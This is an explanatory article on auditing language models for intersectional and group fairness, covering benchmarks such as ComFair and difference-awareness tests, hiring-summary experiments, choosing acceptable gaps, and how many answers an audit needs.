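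Using fewer profiles leaves many three-attribute combinations untested. Each profile contains ten, so 30 profiles can cover at most 300 of the 580, leaving out at least 280. Results for the pairs that are covered can also be hard to interpret. Only one of the 30 profiles would be both Black and Muslim, and if that applicant is also a disabled woman of 70, a rejection could have any of several causes. Pairwise coverage works well for finding two settings that always crash a program when combined. But a disparity is a difference in rates, so the auditor has to test each pair many times while varying the other attributes.

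Comparing all 155 two-attribute groups can still miss disparities that appear only when three attributes are combined. For example, a model might recommend an applicant only if an odd number of these statements are true: she is a woman, she is Black, she is disabled. If all eight combinations are equally common, the model recommends half of Black women, half of disabled women and half of every other two-attribute group. Yet it recommends every disabled Black woman and no disabled white woman. A real model is unlikely to follow such an exact rule, but two-attribute comparisons would also miss a weaker effect of the same kind.

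An auditor can also use earlier answers to choose what to test next. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, describe an auditing program that chooses its queries from a pool of cases and learns how the model's treatment differs between groups, without reconstructing the model. It estimates the largest gap between any two groups and records which one does better. They prove limits on how many queries this takes, and a second version accounts for a model owner who falsifies some answers to hide a disparity. The auditor still has to supply the groups.

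The auditor should check any finding on new cases, as in the search for overlooked attributes. If a model recommended every profile half the time and the auditor collected ten answers for each, about eight of the 720 profiles would get one recommendation or none by chance.

Naming groups in advance avoids most of this, and research on discrimination by people can suggest which groups to name. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) cites a study in which women with Turkish names got fewer interview invitations than women with German names, and fewer still if they wore a headscarf. An employer in Germany has good reason to test that combination thoroughly. But a list of known problems will omit any that are peculiar to the model, so the auditor should also test some randomly drawn profiles, as when choosing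 which uses to test.

### Adding attributes to old tests

The most extensive test of combinations for language models so far is ComFair, a benchmark Zhang and colleagues built by inserting words into items from BBQ and three other datasets. For example, a question about a man and a woman becomes one about an Asian man and an Asian woman, with nothing else changed. GPT-5.2 inserted the words and filtered out impossible results such as a "child female employee". Experts then checked a tenth of the remaining items and approved 93.5% of those. The researchers tested ten models on the resulting 479,066 altered items, each linked to its original.

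| Task | What the model does | Altered items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Judges whether a statement reflects a stereotype | 246,050 | F1 |
| Selection | Answers a multiple-choice question | 119,002 | F1 |
| Continuation | Continues an article that invites a stereotype | 39,795 | Bias rating from a model judge |
| Conversation | Replies to a remark that invites a stereotype | 74,219 | Bias rating from a model judge |

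For recognition and selection, Zhang and colleagues track individual answers:

$$\text{aggravation} = P(\text{wrong after} \mid \text{right before}), \qquad \text{masking} = P(\text{right after} \mid \text{wrong before})$$

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 original items right. If nine of those turn wrong and five of the ten errors turn right, aggravation is 10% and masking is 50%, while accuracy falls only from 90% to 86%. (For continuation and conversation, the same two words mean the average size of the increases and decreases in the bias rating, so the figures aren't comparable across tasks.)

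A small change in F1 can hide many changes in individual answers. Adding "Black" to selection questions about gender raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 slightly, from 0.776 to 0.797, but almost 10% of its right answers became wrong and 48% of its wrong answers became right. The second figure, the masking rate, can mislead when a model makes few errors. GPT-5 mini's masking rate reached 100% when "White" was added to selection questions, but its original F1 was 0.988, so it had very few wrong answers to correct.

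Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most striking recognition result. On items about gender, adding "White" lowered its F1 from 0.471 to 0.353, and adding "Black" raised it to 0.641. The added word describes both people in an item, so this doesn't show that the model treats Black people better than white people. The model may be more likely to call a statement a stereotype when it mentions Black people, which would raise F1 if most of the statements are stereotypes. Qwen3-8B's results make that explanation more plausible. It gave the same answers with either word or neither, and its F1 was 0.891. A model that called every statement a stereotype would get the same score if about 80% of them were stereotypes.

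In the continuation task, adding "White" to prompts about gender raised the bias rating of all ten models, by up to 11.4 points on a scale of about 100. Adding "Black" raised the rating for six models and lowered it for four. GPT-5.2 gave these ratings, and human raters agreed with it on the direction of change in 35 of 40 comparisons. In the conversation task, ratings changed by less than three points in every comparison of gender and race.

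To test whether any extra word would have had the same effect, the researchers inserted "standing" in the same position in selection items for five models. On average, "standing" changed F1 by −0.008, compared with +0.025 for "White" and +0.102 for "Black". This is some evidence that the models reacted to race, but three of the five models produced nearly all of the effect. The figures also disagree with the main selection results, where "Black" changed GPT-5 mini's F1 by +0.004 rather than the +0.201 found in this check. The paper does not explain the difference, and it reports no such check for the other tasks.

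Zhang and colleagues also found that adding attributes often changed the models' rankings, which matters to anyone who uses a benchmark to choose a model. Some of these changes reflect only small differences in score. Adding "Black" to selection questions about gender moved the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 from fourth place to eighth, but its F1 fell by only 0.012. Models with such close scores could change places for trivial reasons, and each model answered each item only once.

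None of the ten models is among the newest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. The identities are synthetic, and the items state them outright, as in "the old Black woman". Zhang and colleagues present ComFair as a test of whether a benchmark's conclusions hold after a small change, and it is better suited to that than to showing how a model treats older Black women.

### Which combinations count

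Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups in a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, before including age. If an auditor keeps dividing groups, each will eventually contain one person, for whom a model's accuracy is either 0% or 100%. An auditor who stops sooner has to explain why the list includes disability but not, say, having a foreign degree. Critics argue that there is no rule for where to stop. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that using computational methods to limit the groups is arbitrary and risks repeating the gerrymandering that the limits were supposed to prevent.

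The reference class problem is a related puzzle in the philosophy of probability. A borrower may be a nurse, a parent and a resident of a poor district, and the repayment rate may differ in each of those groups, so it is unclear which rate applies to her. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) connects this problem to calibration. It calls averages and base rates "statistical fictions" but argues that they still matter for treating real people fairly.

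Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose that a group deserves protection if a simple enough rule could have identified it from the data in advance. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that its dry days were given a higher chance of rain than the second city's dry days. But nobody could have picked out those days beforehand, so the rule doesn't require protecting them as a group.

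That answers the objection that groups can be subdivided endlessly, but it doesn't help an auditor decide which groups matter morally. A simple rule can define people born on a Tuesday as easily as disabled women, and it can't identify non-binary applicants if the form offers only "male" and "female".

A narrower rule would count only disadvantages that the separate attributes can't explain. Kanubala and Valera measure this for two attributes with the interaction

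$$P_{11} - P_{10} - P_{01} + P_{00}$$

where $P_{11}$ is the approval rate for people with both attributes, $P_{10}$ and $P_{01}$ are the rates for people with only one, and $P_{00}$ is the rate for people with neither. For Black women in the opening table it is $10 - 47.5 - 45 + 37.9 = -44.6$ points. If the rates were instead 40% for Black women, 50% for Black men and for white women, and 60% for white men, the interaction would be zero.

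They tested existing measures of intersectional fairness on synthetic loan decisions and got higher readings for separate, additive biases than for an interaction alone. The comparison depends partly on how strong they made each bias. In the interaction-only data, they also raised or lowered outcomes for just one of the four groups, which would by itself create an overall gap between men and women. Their distinction is still useful because the measures can't show which kind of bias caused a gap, but it is a poor reason to ignore additive bias. In the second set of rates, Black women are 20 points behind white men, and they lose just as many interviews whether or not the interaction is zero.

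Himmelreich and colleagues raise a different objection, about group size. The formula from Kearns and colleagues multiplies each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. In the opening table, white men are 56% of applicants and fall 2.1 points below the overall rate, so their figure is 0.012, the same as for Black women, who fall 30 points below it. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection. Foulds (2019) makes the same criticism and proposes using the ratio of any two groups' rates, whatever the groups' sizes. In the table, Black men's rate is 4.75 times Black women's.

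The weighting can also discourage an auditor from collecting more data on a small group. If a model is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall, the formula gives 0.007 when the group supplies 1% of the data. If the group's share rose to 20% with the same accuracies, the result would be 0.14, and the model would look 20 times less fair although its behavior had not changed.

Kearns and colleagues weighted gaps by group size because nobody can reliably measure a rate from a handful of people. Dropping the weighting brings that problem back. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that a fixed threshold treats large and small populations alike, so an auditor may dismiss a small but certain gap in a large group while acting on a large gap that might be due to chance in a small one.

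Himmelreich and colleagues propose setting the same minimum level of performance for every group, such as 80% accuracy, and testing statistically whether the model meets it for each one. This holds the model to the same standard for small groups as for large ones. However, a model that is 81% accurate for older Black women and 99% accurate for everyone else would pass, and people who think fairness means equality will reject that result. The auditor also still needs a list of groups to test.

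The grounds for ranking single attributes can also supply much of that list, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute wants more stakeholders to help choose. These grounds don't set an exact stopping point, but they give an employer a much better reason to test women who wear headscarves than to test an arbitrary group, such as people born on a Tuesday. For groups on the list with few answers, the result depends heavily on where the burden of proof lies. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimistic test, which accepts a model unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, and a pessimistic test, which rejects it until the data show that every group is above the minimum. An employer using the optimistic test could pass its model by collecting very few answers about older Black women, but under the pessimistic test it would have to collect more.

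## Building a test for one use

A fairness test can mislead even when it covers the right task and the right groups. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical employer choosing among five small models to summarise applications for a social worker's job in New York, so that a hiring manager could read two or three sentences instead of a résumé. To compare the models, the researchers had GPT-4o write 250 résumés without names, then made four copies of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants respectively. Each model summarised all 1,000 versions.

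Zollo and colleagues found that summaries could score about equally well for every group and still lead to different interview rates. They measured summary quality with ROUGE, which scores how much wording a text shares with a reference text, and used summaries by the larger Llama-3-70B as the reference. Each model's scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average. But when a language model acting as the hiring manager read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it offered white candidates interviews at a rate about five percentage points higher than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same résumés. With summaries from Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap was under two points. An employer who compared only ROUGE scores could have deployed Llama-2-7B and reported that it served every group equally well.

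Few employers would pick any of these models today, but an employer could make the same mistake with a current model. A context-specific test, built around the inputs, population and consequences of one use, makes that mistake less likely. The auditor should make most of the decisions about how to build the test before seeing any results.

### The decision and the people it affects

Truong and colleagues recommend first stating what the auditor wants to measure, in which outputs and for which people. The employer might write "the difference between racial groups in the share of social work applicants who get an interview after a manager reads the model's summary". With a vaguer aim, such as checking the summaries for bias, the employer could have accepted the equal ROUGE scores as an answer.

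The statement also makes clear who bears the harm. The manager uses the model, but the applicants lose interviews, and they never see the summaries. The manager is unlikely to complain on their behalf, because a summary that omits someone's strengths can still read well. Similarly, the hospital's doctors might be pleased with drafts that save them typing while some patients get worse advice.

Naming the decision can also change which laws matter. Zollo and colleagues explain that under the American doctrine of disparate impact, an employer may have to give up a tool that causes a racial gap in hiring if a less discriminatory one would meet the same business need. Gemma-2-2B might have been that alternative, since its summaries had only slightly lower ROUGE scores, but an employer that compared only those scores would have had no reason to prefer it.

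### When equal treatment is the error

Most matched-pair tests assume that both versions should get the same answer. That is right for the social workers' résumés but wrong for a synagogue hiring a rabbi, which may lawfully turn away Catholics. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Fairness Problem* (2025) recounts that Google's Gemini advised treating Catholic and Jewish applicants for such a job the same. Claude wrongly said that the US military's fitness requirements are the same for men and women. A test that checked only for differences would count both answers as fair.

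In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group membership. They built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models can tell when group membership matters. Four sets contain factual questions, such as which religious groups have the stronger claim to asylum from a given country. The other four contain questions that depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. In every set, 1,000 questions call for a distinction between groups and 1,000 call for equal treatment. A team member with legal training drew the legal questions from American case law. In one, a shop bans headwear and the model must decide whether the shop could forbid a job applicant's baseball cap, her hijab or neither.

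Let $A$ be the number of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group, and $W$ the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly picks a group. The two scores are

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1{,}000} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

Random guessing scores about a third on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that never answered "both the same", but always found the right group when there was one, would have a perfect difference awareness score but a contextual awareness score of only 0.5.

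Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored 0.95 or more on BBQ and on the decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues, but they rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new tests. A score of 0.75 means that a model was wrong in 25% of cases. Stanford HAI describes these errors as wrongly treating groups the same, but they also include picking the wrong group.

More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, and instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. One of these instructions was the warning about illegal discrimination that Tamkin and colleagues had used to reduce Claude 2.0's disparities. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation could switch to saying that neither sex was.

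Newer models still have this weakness. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the four value-based sets to ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's difference awareness was 17% on harmful assumptions, 27% on offensive phrases, 40% on cultural appropriation and 77% on affirmative action. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they might do better if given time to reason.

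When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna first whether group membership mattered, all four of its scores rose, to between 42% and 90%. On affirmative action, however, it judged that 97% of the questions called for a distinction, when only half did. The share of equal-treatment questions it got right fell from about 44% to 14%. A general instruction to notice differences can therefore replace missed distinctions with unwarranted ones.

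The value-based sets are also limited, whatever model is tested, because their correct answers depend on values that people dispute. For example, a question about whether to raise the number of Black teachers has a correct answer only for people who agree on affirmative action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their purposes and not to average across them. Four of the eight sets concern the United States, and none covers medical reasons for treating groups differently.

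The hospital would have to write its own questions. Its doctors could list common complaints and mark whether the patient's sex or age should change the reply to each. Abdominal pain calls for a different answer in a woman who might be pregnant than in a man, but the answer for a splinter should be the same for both. The auditor can then count missed distinctions separately from needless ones, because a single total could hide a model's failure to consider pregnancy if it handled splinters correctly.

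### Choosing a measure

A measure is valid if it captures the unfairness it is named for. Equal ROUGE scores were not a valid measure of equal treatment in the résumé case, because sharing words with a reference summary has little to do with impressing a manager. Zollo and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2-7B summarised the same résumé under two names.

| | John Harris | Diego Hernandez |
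|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Length in characters | 1,009 | 733 |
| Words suggesting emotional intelligence | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated manager's decision | Interview | No interview |

Hernandez's summary scored higher on ROUGE, but only Harris's included the word "compassionate", which matters for a social worker. One pair proves little, so the researchers measured how much each model's summaries differed on average between racial groups in sentiment, length, and use of words for emotional intelligence, such as "caring", and for reliability, such as "punctual". Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, which led to the largest interview gaps, did badly on these measures, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B did relatively well.

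Five models are too few to establish that such measures predict who gets interviews, and each measure can fail. A longer summary may dwell on a weakness. The word "caring" may help an applicant for social work but count against someone applying to run a construction site. Truong and colleagues warn that sentiment scores can miss patronising praise. They also describe toxicity detectors that partly measured dialect, flagging speech from minority groups about twice as often as other text. The employer could guard against such failures by asking managers beforehand which details change their decisions, then deleting those details from a good summary to check whether the measure falls.

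A measure should also stay roughly the same when irrelevant details of the test change. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) put questions from BBQ and the difference-awareness tests to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each of 22 formats five times, varying how the options were labelled and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. In the median case, format accounted for 55% to 61% of the variance in BBQ scores and 85% to 90% in difference-awareness scores. On BBQ's sexual orientation questions, where a score of zero means no bias, GLM 4.7 Flash's bias score ranged from −0.145 to +0.005 depending on the format.

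Those percentages are less damning than they sound, because they describe variance within one model and one category of question. They do not show that format matters more than the choice of model. With 22 formats and five runs of each, format would also appear to explain about 19% of the variance by chance. But the models' rankings also changed drastically between formats, which is a serious problem for anyone using such a benchmark to choose a model. A test of the employer's summariser avoids much of this problem by using the same instructions and format as the deployed system.

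### Gathering realistic inputs

In the 2024 study, GPT-4o wrote the résumés from randomly drawn traits such as age, hobbies and pet ownership, with an instruction to make every applicant qualified. Résumés made this way are easy to produce but may be tidier and more alike than real applications. An employer's best source is its own past applications, with the names removed and a lawful basis for reuse, but independent researchers rarely have these. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 2,484 public résumés in 24 occupational categories, apparently from a commercial résumé-building site.

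The inputs should include borderline cases, such as applicants a manager would hesitate over. If every applicant is outstanding, all of them will get interviews, and the test will find no gap even if the model treats borderline applicants unfairly.

Some inputs should also have a known right answer. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 186 job advertisements and had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications for each. They then removed some required qualifications to make a weaker applicant, or added preferred ones to make a stronger one. A sound screener should choose the stronger of two unequal applicants. If they are equally qualified, it should decline to choose or, if it has to pick one, choose the applicant from each group about half the time.

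Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified applicant in 96% of pairs, but many of the models did not reach 95%. The models also did not reliably decline to choose when two applicants were equally qualified, and in software engineering some of them favoured Black and female applicants. Checks like these stop an auditor from giving a good report to a useless system, such as a summariser that treats all groups alike but leaves out everybody's professional licence.

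### Changing the attribute cue

Researchers can change more than the attribute cue without noticing. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded their instructions for part of a hiring test, and in that part the Black and white names appeared on different applications. They seemed to find a penalty of 0.32 points against Black applicants on a five-point scale, but the difference was 0.01 when they compared names on the same applications.

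Sometimes researchers change more than one cue to make an application more lifelike. Keita and colleagues signalled gender with a name, a title and pronouns, and also gave men descriptions such as "decisive" and women descriptions such as "empathetic". Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, all estimated salaries between 1% and 2.8% higher for the men. To find out why, the researchers used the same descriptions for both sexes in 300 résumés. A man's name, title and pronouns then raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four acting as a senior expert. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest.

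Whether to include the adjectives depends on what the test is meant to measure. If men describe themselves as "decisive" more often than women do, a model that favors the word will disadvantage women in practice. But that result would not show that the model reacts to gender itself.

A cue can also be too weak. In a check on 504 versions, four models almost always recognised the applicant's group when Keita and colleagues had made the applicant Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic. They recognised it in only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones. In most of the misses, they answered that they couldn't tell. A finding of no disparity means very little if the model missed the group's cue, so an auditor should check recognition first.

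Other swaps produce an implausible person, such as a man who attended a women's college or a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience. A model may react to the contradiction instead of the attribute. Even a grammatically perfect swap can change the meaning. Stanford HAI points out that a "Women in STEM" group and a "Men in STEM" group have different connotations, whereas women's tennis and men's tennis do not. An auditor can ask people who don't know the test's purpose to mark inputs that look odd, then repair or drop those inputs. But dropping résumés that list a women's engineering society could hide unfair treatment, because that membership may be what triggers it. Those résumés need a separate comparison, perhaps with résumés that list a society of the same professional standing and no link to gender.

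### Choosing between two candidates

A model may treat groups differently when it has to choose between applicants, as recruiters often do. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 24 scenarios. The chosen person received a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage, in half the scenarios and suffered a harm, such as eviction or dismissal, in the rest. Each pair of people was described in two documents with different contents, both written by language models. Every pair appeared twice, with the names and stated genders swapped, so a model that ignored gender would choose women half the time no matter which document was better.

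When the outcome was welcome, the models chose women in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions, so the share of pairs in which the woman was chosen both times was 12.8 percentage points higher than the share in which the man was. The models chose women less often, 54.1% of the time, when only names indicated gender, and the gender difference was not significant in the two medical scenarios, organ transplants and urgent treatment. When the outcome was unwelcome, the models chose men 51.3% of the time, close to parity. Most models showed no significant difference between ethnic groups.

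The order of the documents mattered slightly more than gender. In the welcome scenarios, the models chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time. Rozado listed men and women first equally often, so order can't explain the preference for women. But an auditor who always listed the man first could have missed that preference. If the two effects simply add, the models would appear to choose women 49% of the time in that test, and 64% of the time if the woman were always listed first. Running every pair in both orders removes the problem. In a deployed system, Rozado recommends averaging several decisions with the candidates in random order.

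Side-by-side comparisons can also produce nothing but ties. Vohra and Ravikiran had five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, rank four applicants for jobs, loans and medical care. When the applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models declared a tie every time. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence of racial fairness in particular. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. The researchers got usable rankings only by mixing stronger and weaker applications and rotating the names among them, so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place in the list.

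Some employers assess applicants one at a time rather than comparing them directly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave models one applicant at a time for real job postings and had them decide, yes or no, whether to offer a telephone interview. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes five models that scored equally qualified men and women in a Japanese setting.

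| Study | What the models did | Direction of the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Chose one of two people | Women favoured, 56.4% to 43.6%, when the outcome was welcome |
| Gao and colleagues | Answered yes or no for one applicant | GPT-3.5, from 2023: men favoured by 1.9 points and white applicants by 2.1. Later models: women favoured by up to 5.8 points and Black applicants by up to 3.0, or no clear gap |
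| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Scored applicants in Japan | Women favoured by 0.16 points on average, significantly in four of five models |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated a salary | Men favoured by 1% to 2.8% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rated, accepted or ranked applicants | No difference between groups that survived correction for the number of comparisons |

These studies used different models and applications, so the table can't show that the form of the question caused the disagreement. It does show that an auditor shouldn't assume which group a model will favour. For example, GPT-4o-mini estimated lower salaries for women in the study by Keita and colleagues, while Gao and colleagues found that almost every model newer than GPT-3.5 either favoured female applicants or showed no gap. Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.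 An employer that wants equal treatment should therefore apply the same limit whether a gap favours women or men.

### Following the output to its consequence

Because the manager decides who gets an interview, the test has to include that decision. Zollo and colleagues simulated it by having Llama-3-70B rate each summary from 1 to 10 and counting a rating of 9 or more as an interview.

This simulated manager is the weakest part of the study. The cut-off was arbitrary, and the gap might have been quite different with a cut-off of 8. Llama-3-70B had also written the reference summaries for the ROUGE scores, so the same model influenced both halves of the comparison. A real manager might open the full résumé, remember the previous candidate or start skimming after reading many summaries. The researchers did not present the experiment as a faithful simulation of hiring. It shows that equal ROUGE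 scores can accompany unequal decisions, which is enough to discredit ROUGE as a fairness test, but it can't show how many real applicants would lose an interview.

The simulated manager could also have been racially biased. To check, the researchers had Llama-2-7B write the summaries without seeing any names, then added the names afterwards. The interview rate was then 38.4% for the most favoured group and 36.4% for the least favoured, a gap of 2 points, compared with 5.2 points when Llama-2-7B saw the names. Zollo and colleagues concluded that the summaries were probably the main source of the gap. But with 250 résumés per group, the two gaps amount to only five and 13 interviews, so the evidence for this is weak.

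A better design would show managers the summary written for Harris and the one written for Hernandez, each under both names. Suppose that with the summary written for a white name, managers interview 40% of applicants when the name shown is white and 38% when it is Hispanic. With the summary written for a Hispanic name, they interview 37% and 35%. The summary written for the Hispanic name then lowers the interview rate by three percentage points, and the Hispanic name itself lowers it by two. The employer could fix the summary by changing the model, but would have to address the managers' own bias separately.

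The employer should use real managers if it can afford to. Even 20 recruiters who each read 50 summaries would provide 1,000 decisions, and no recruiter would have to see the same résumé twice. Simulated managers are still useful for choosing which models to put through this more expensive test. Similarly, the hospital can ask a model whether a draft reply would send a patient to the emergency department, or it can ask doctors or patients what they would do after reading the reply.

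### Setting the acceptable gap in advance

Nearly every test will find some gap, so the auditor needs to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Truong and colleagues examined three widely used measures of stereotyping and found that none had a threshold for an acceptable result. They argue that the threshold must depend on the use. Producing offensive text 1% of the time might be tolerable for a general assistant but not for a chatbot that offers mental health support.

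The employer can choose a limit by working out how a gap would affect people. Suppose 2,000 Black applicants apply each year and one interview in five leads to a job. Each percentage point of the gap then means 20 fewer interviews and about four fewer jobs for them. A three-point limit would mean accepting the loss of up to 12 jobs a year, and the employer can discuss that figure with its lawyers, its staff and the people affected. An employer that borrows a limit from elsewhere, such as the 80% rule, may not see how much harm it is accepting. If the most favoured group had an interview rate of 38%, a 5.2-point gap would comfortably satisfy that rule, with a ratio of 0.86.

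The employer has to fix the limit before seeing the results. With a limit of three points, it would have rejected Llama-2-7B and accepted Gemma-2-2B. With a limit of six, it could have kept both. An employer that already preferred Llama-2-7B for its ROUGE scores could look at the gap and sincerely decide that six points was reasonable. For the same reason, the employer has to choose the measure, the inputs to exclude and the manager's cut-off in advance.

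A limit is useful only if the test can detect a gap of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial disparities in their medical rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably tell one of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. When they extended the study, they first set a limit of 0.067 places in the ranking, the largest such disparity in earlier research on charitable aid. The extra data on hiring ruled out a penalty that large against Black applicants. In lending and medical care, the smallest effects they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so finding no significant difference there doesn't rule out a penalty above the limit.

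Some uses need more than one limit. The hospital might tolerate a fair number of replies that mention pregnancy needlessly, but almost none that overlook it. The auditor should also record what will happen if the system fails the test. For example, the employer might remove names from the résumés before the model sees them, and then repeat the test.

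## How many answers an audit needs

A model that treats men and women identically will still show a gap in most tests. If it recommends half of all applicants and an auditor tests it on 100 men and 100 women, chance alone produces a gap of five percentage points or more about half the time. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance how many answers to collect, and that number depends mainly on the smallest gap worth detecting.

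### Separate groups and matched pairs

Suppose two separate groups of applicants have recommendation rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ that differ by $\delta$. The auditor needs this many answers from each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms. When no gap exists, only 5% of tests give a result more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a gap of size $\delta$ four times out of five. The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no answers vary. Near a 50% rate each term is about 0.25, so a five-point gap takes

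$$\frac{7.85 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

answers per group. Halving the gap quadruples the number, to about 6,280.

Matched pairs usually need far fewer, because both versions share one résumé and a difference in the applicants' quality can't create a gap. Only the pairs in which the two answers differ show which group the model favours. If a share $d$ of pairs disagree, the auditor needs

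$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. With 10% disagreeing, a five-point gap means that 7.5% of pairs favour one group and 2.5% the other, and the formula gives about 312 pairs. That is 624 answers instead of 3,140. If 30% of pairs disagreed, the auditor would need about 940. If the model decided by tossing a coin, half the pairs would disagree and the number would be back to 1,570, so pairing would save nothing.

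The auditor doesn't control $d$ and has to guess it or run a pilot. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a plan for testing how models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities, assumes that a model will refuse one version of a request but not the other in 30% of pairs. Its 50 pairs would then yield 15 disagreements, and about 84% of those would have to go the same way for the test to have 80% power, which means a gap in refusal rates of roughly 20 points. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 points more often when a sentence gave them a minority religion. The reported p-value implies that about 14% of pairs disagreed, so 10% seems a reasonable guess for a yes-or-no decision. Even at 10%, the 250 résumés in the social-work experiment could reliably reveal only gaps of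 about 5.6 points or more.

Audits of real people can need many more cases, because some fairness standards count only part of the sample. If a hospital's drafts miss 10% of emergencies in one group and 5% in another, the auditor needs about 430 emergencies from each group to detect the difference. With one emergency in every 20 messages, that means 8,600 messages per group. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' risks, estimates that finding a five-point gap in detection rates requires roughly 8,000 patients per group, although its simulations detected the gap only 73% of the time at that size. None of its 78 groups was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

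### Ten answers to one prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same résumé can earn an interview on one run and not on the next. An auditor might run each of 100 résumés ten times and count 1,000 answers, but the ten answers for each résumé all depend on the same qualifications. If a résumé is unusually strong, all ten of its answers will overstate how favorably the model treats applicants in general.

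Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. If $n$ prompts each get $K$ answers, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much prompts differ from one another and $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much answers to the same prompt vary. Repetition reduces only the second term. In Miller's illustration, a prompt's chance of a "yes" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which makes the terms 1/12 and 1/6. The 1,000 answers from 100 résumés are then worth as much as 250 answers from 250 different résumés. However many times the auditor repeated the 100 résumés, they could never be worth more than 300.

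Repeating each question helps more in a matched-pair test because the résumé's overall strength cancels out, leaving only the variation between résumés in how much the name matters. In Miller's example of a paired comparison with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

Making the model always give its most likely answer removes the randomness in its answers, but Miller shows that this can triple the variation between prompts. For example, résumés with a 51% and a 49% chance of an interview become a definite yes and a definite no. It also tests the model in a setting the employer may not use. If the provider reveals the model's probabilities, the auditor can analyse those instead.

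Answers to different prompts can also be correlated. On a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten versions each, mostly translations, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that treated all 2,500 items as independent. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. Auditors create the same problem when they put many names on a few résumés. If each résumé supplies $m$ pairs whose results have correlation $\rho$, dividing the number of pairs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$ gives the equivalent number of independent pairs. Alseelawi and Aljumaily expect a correlation of 0.3 with two pairs per template, which makes 100 pairs equivalent to 77 independent ones. At the same correlation, 1,000 pairs built from only 20 résumés would be equivalent to 64.

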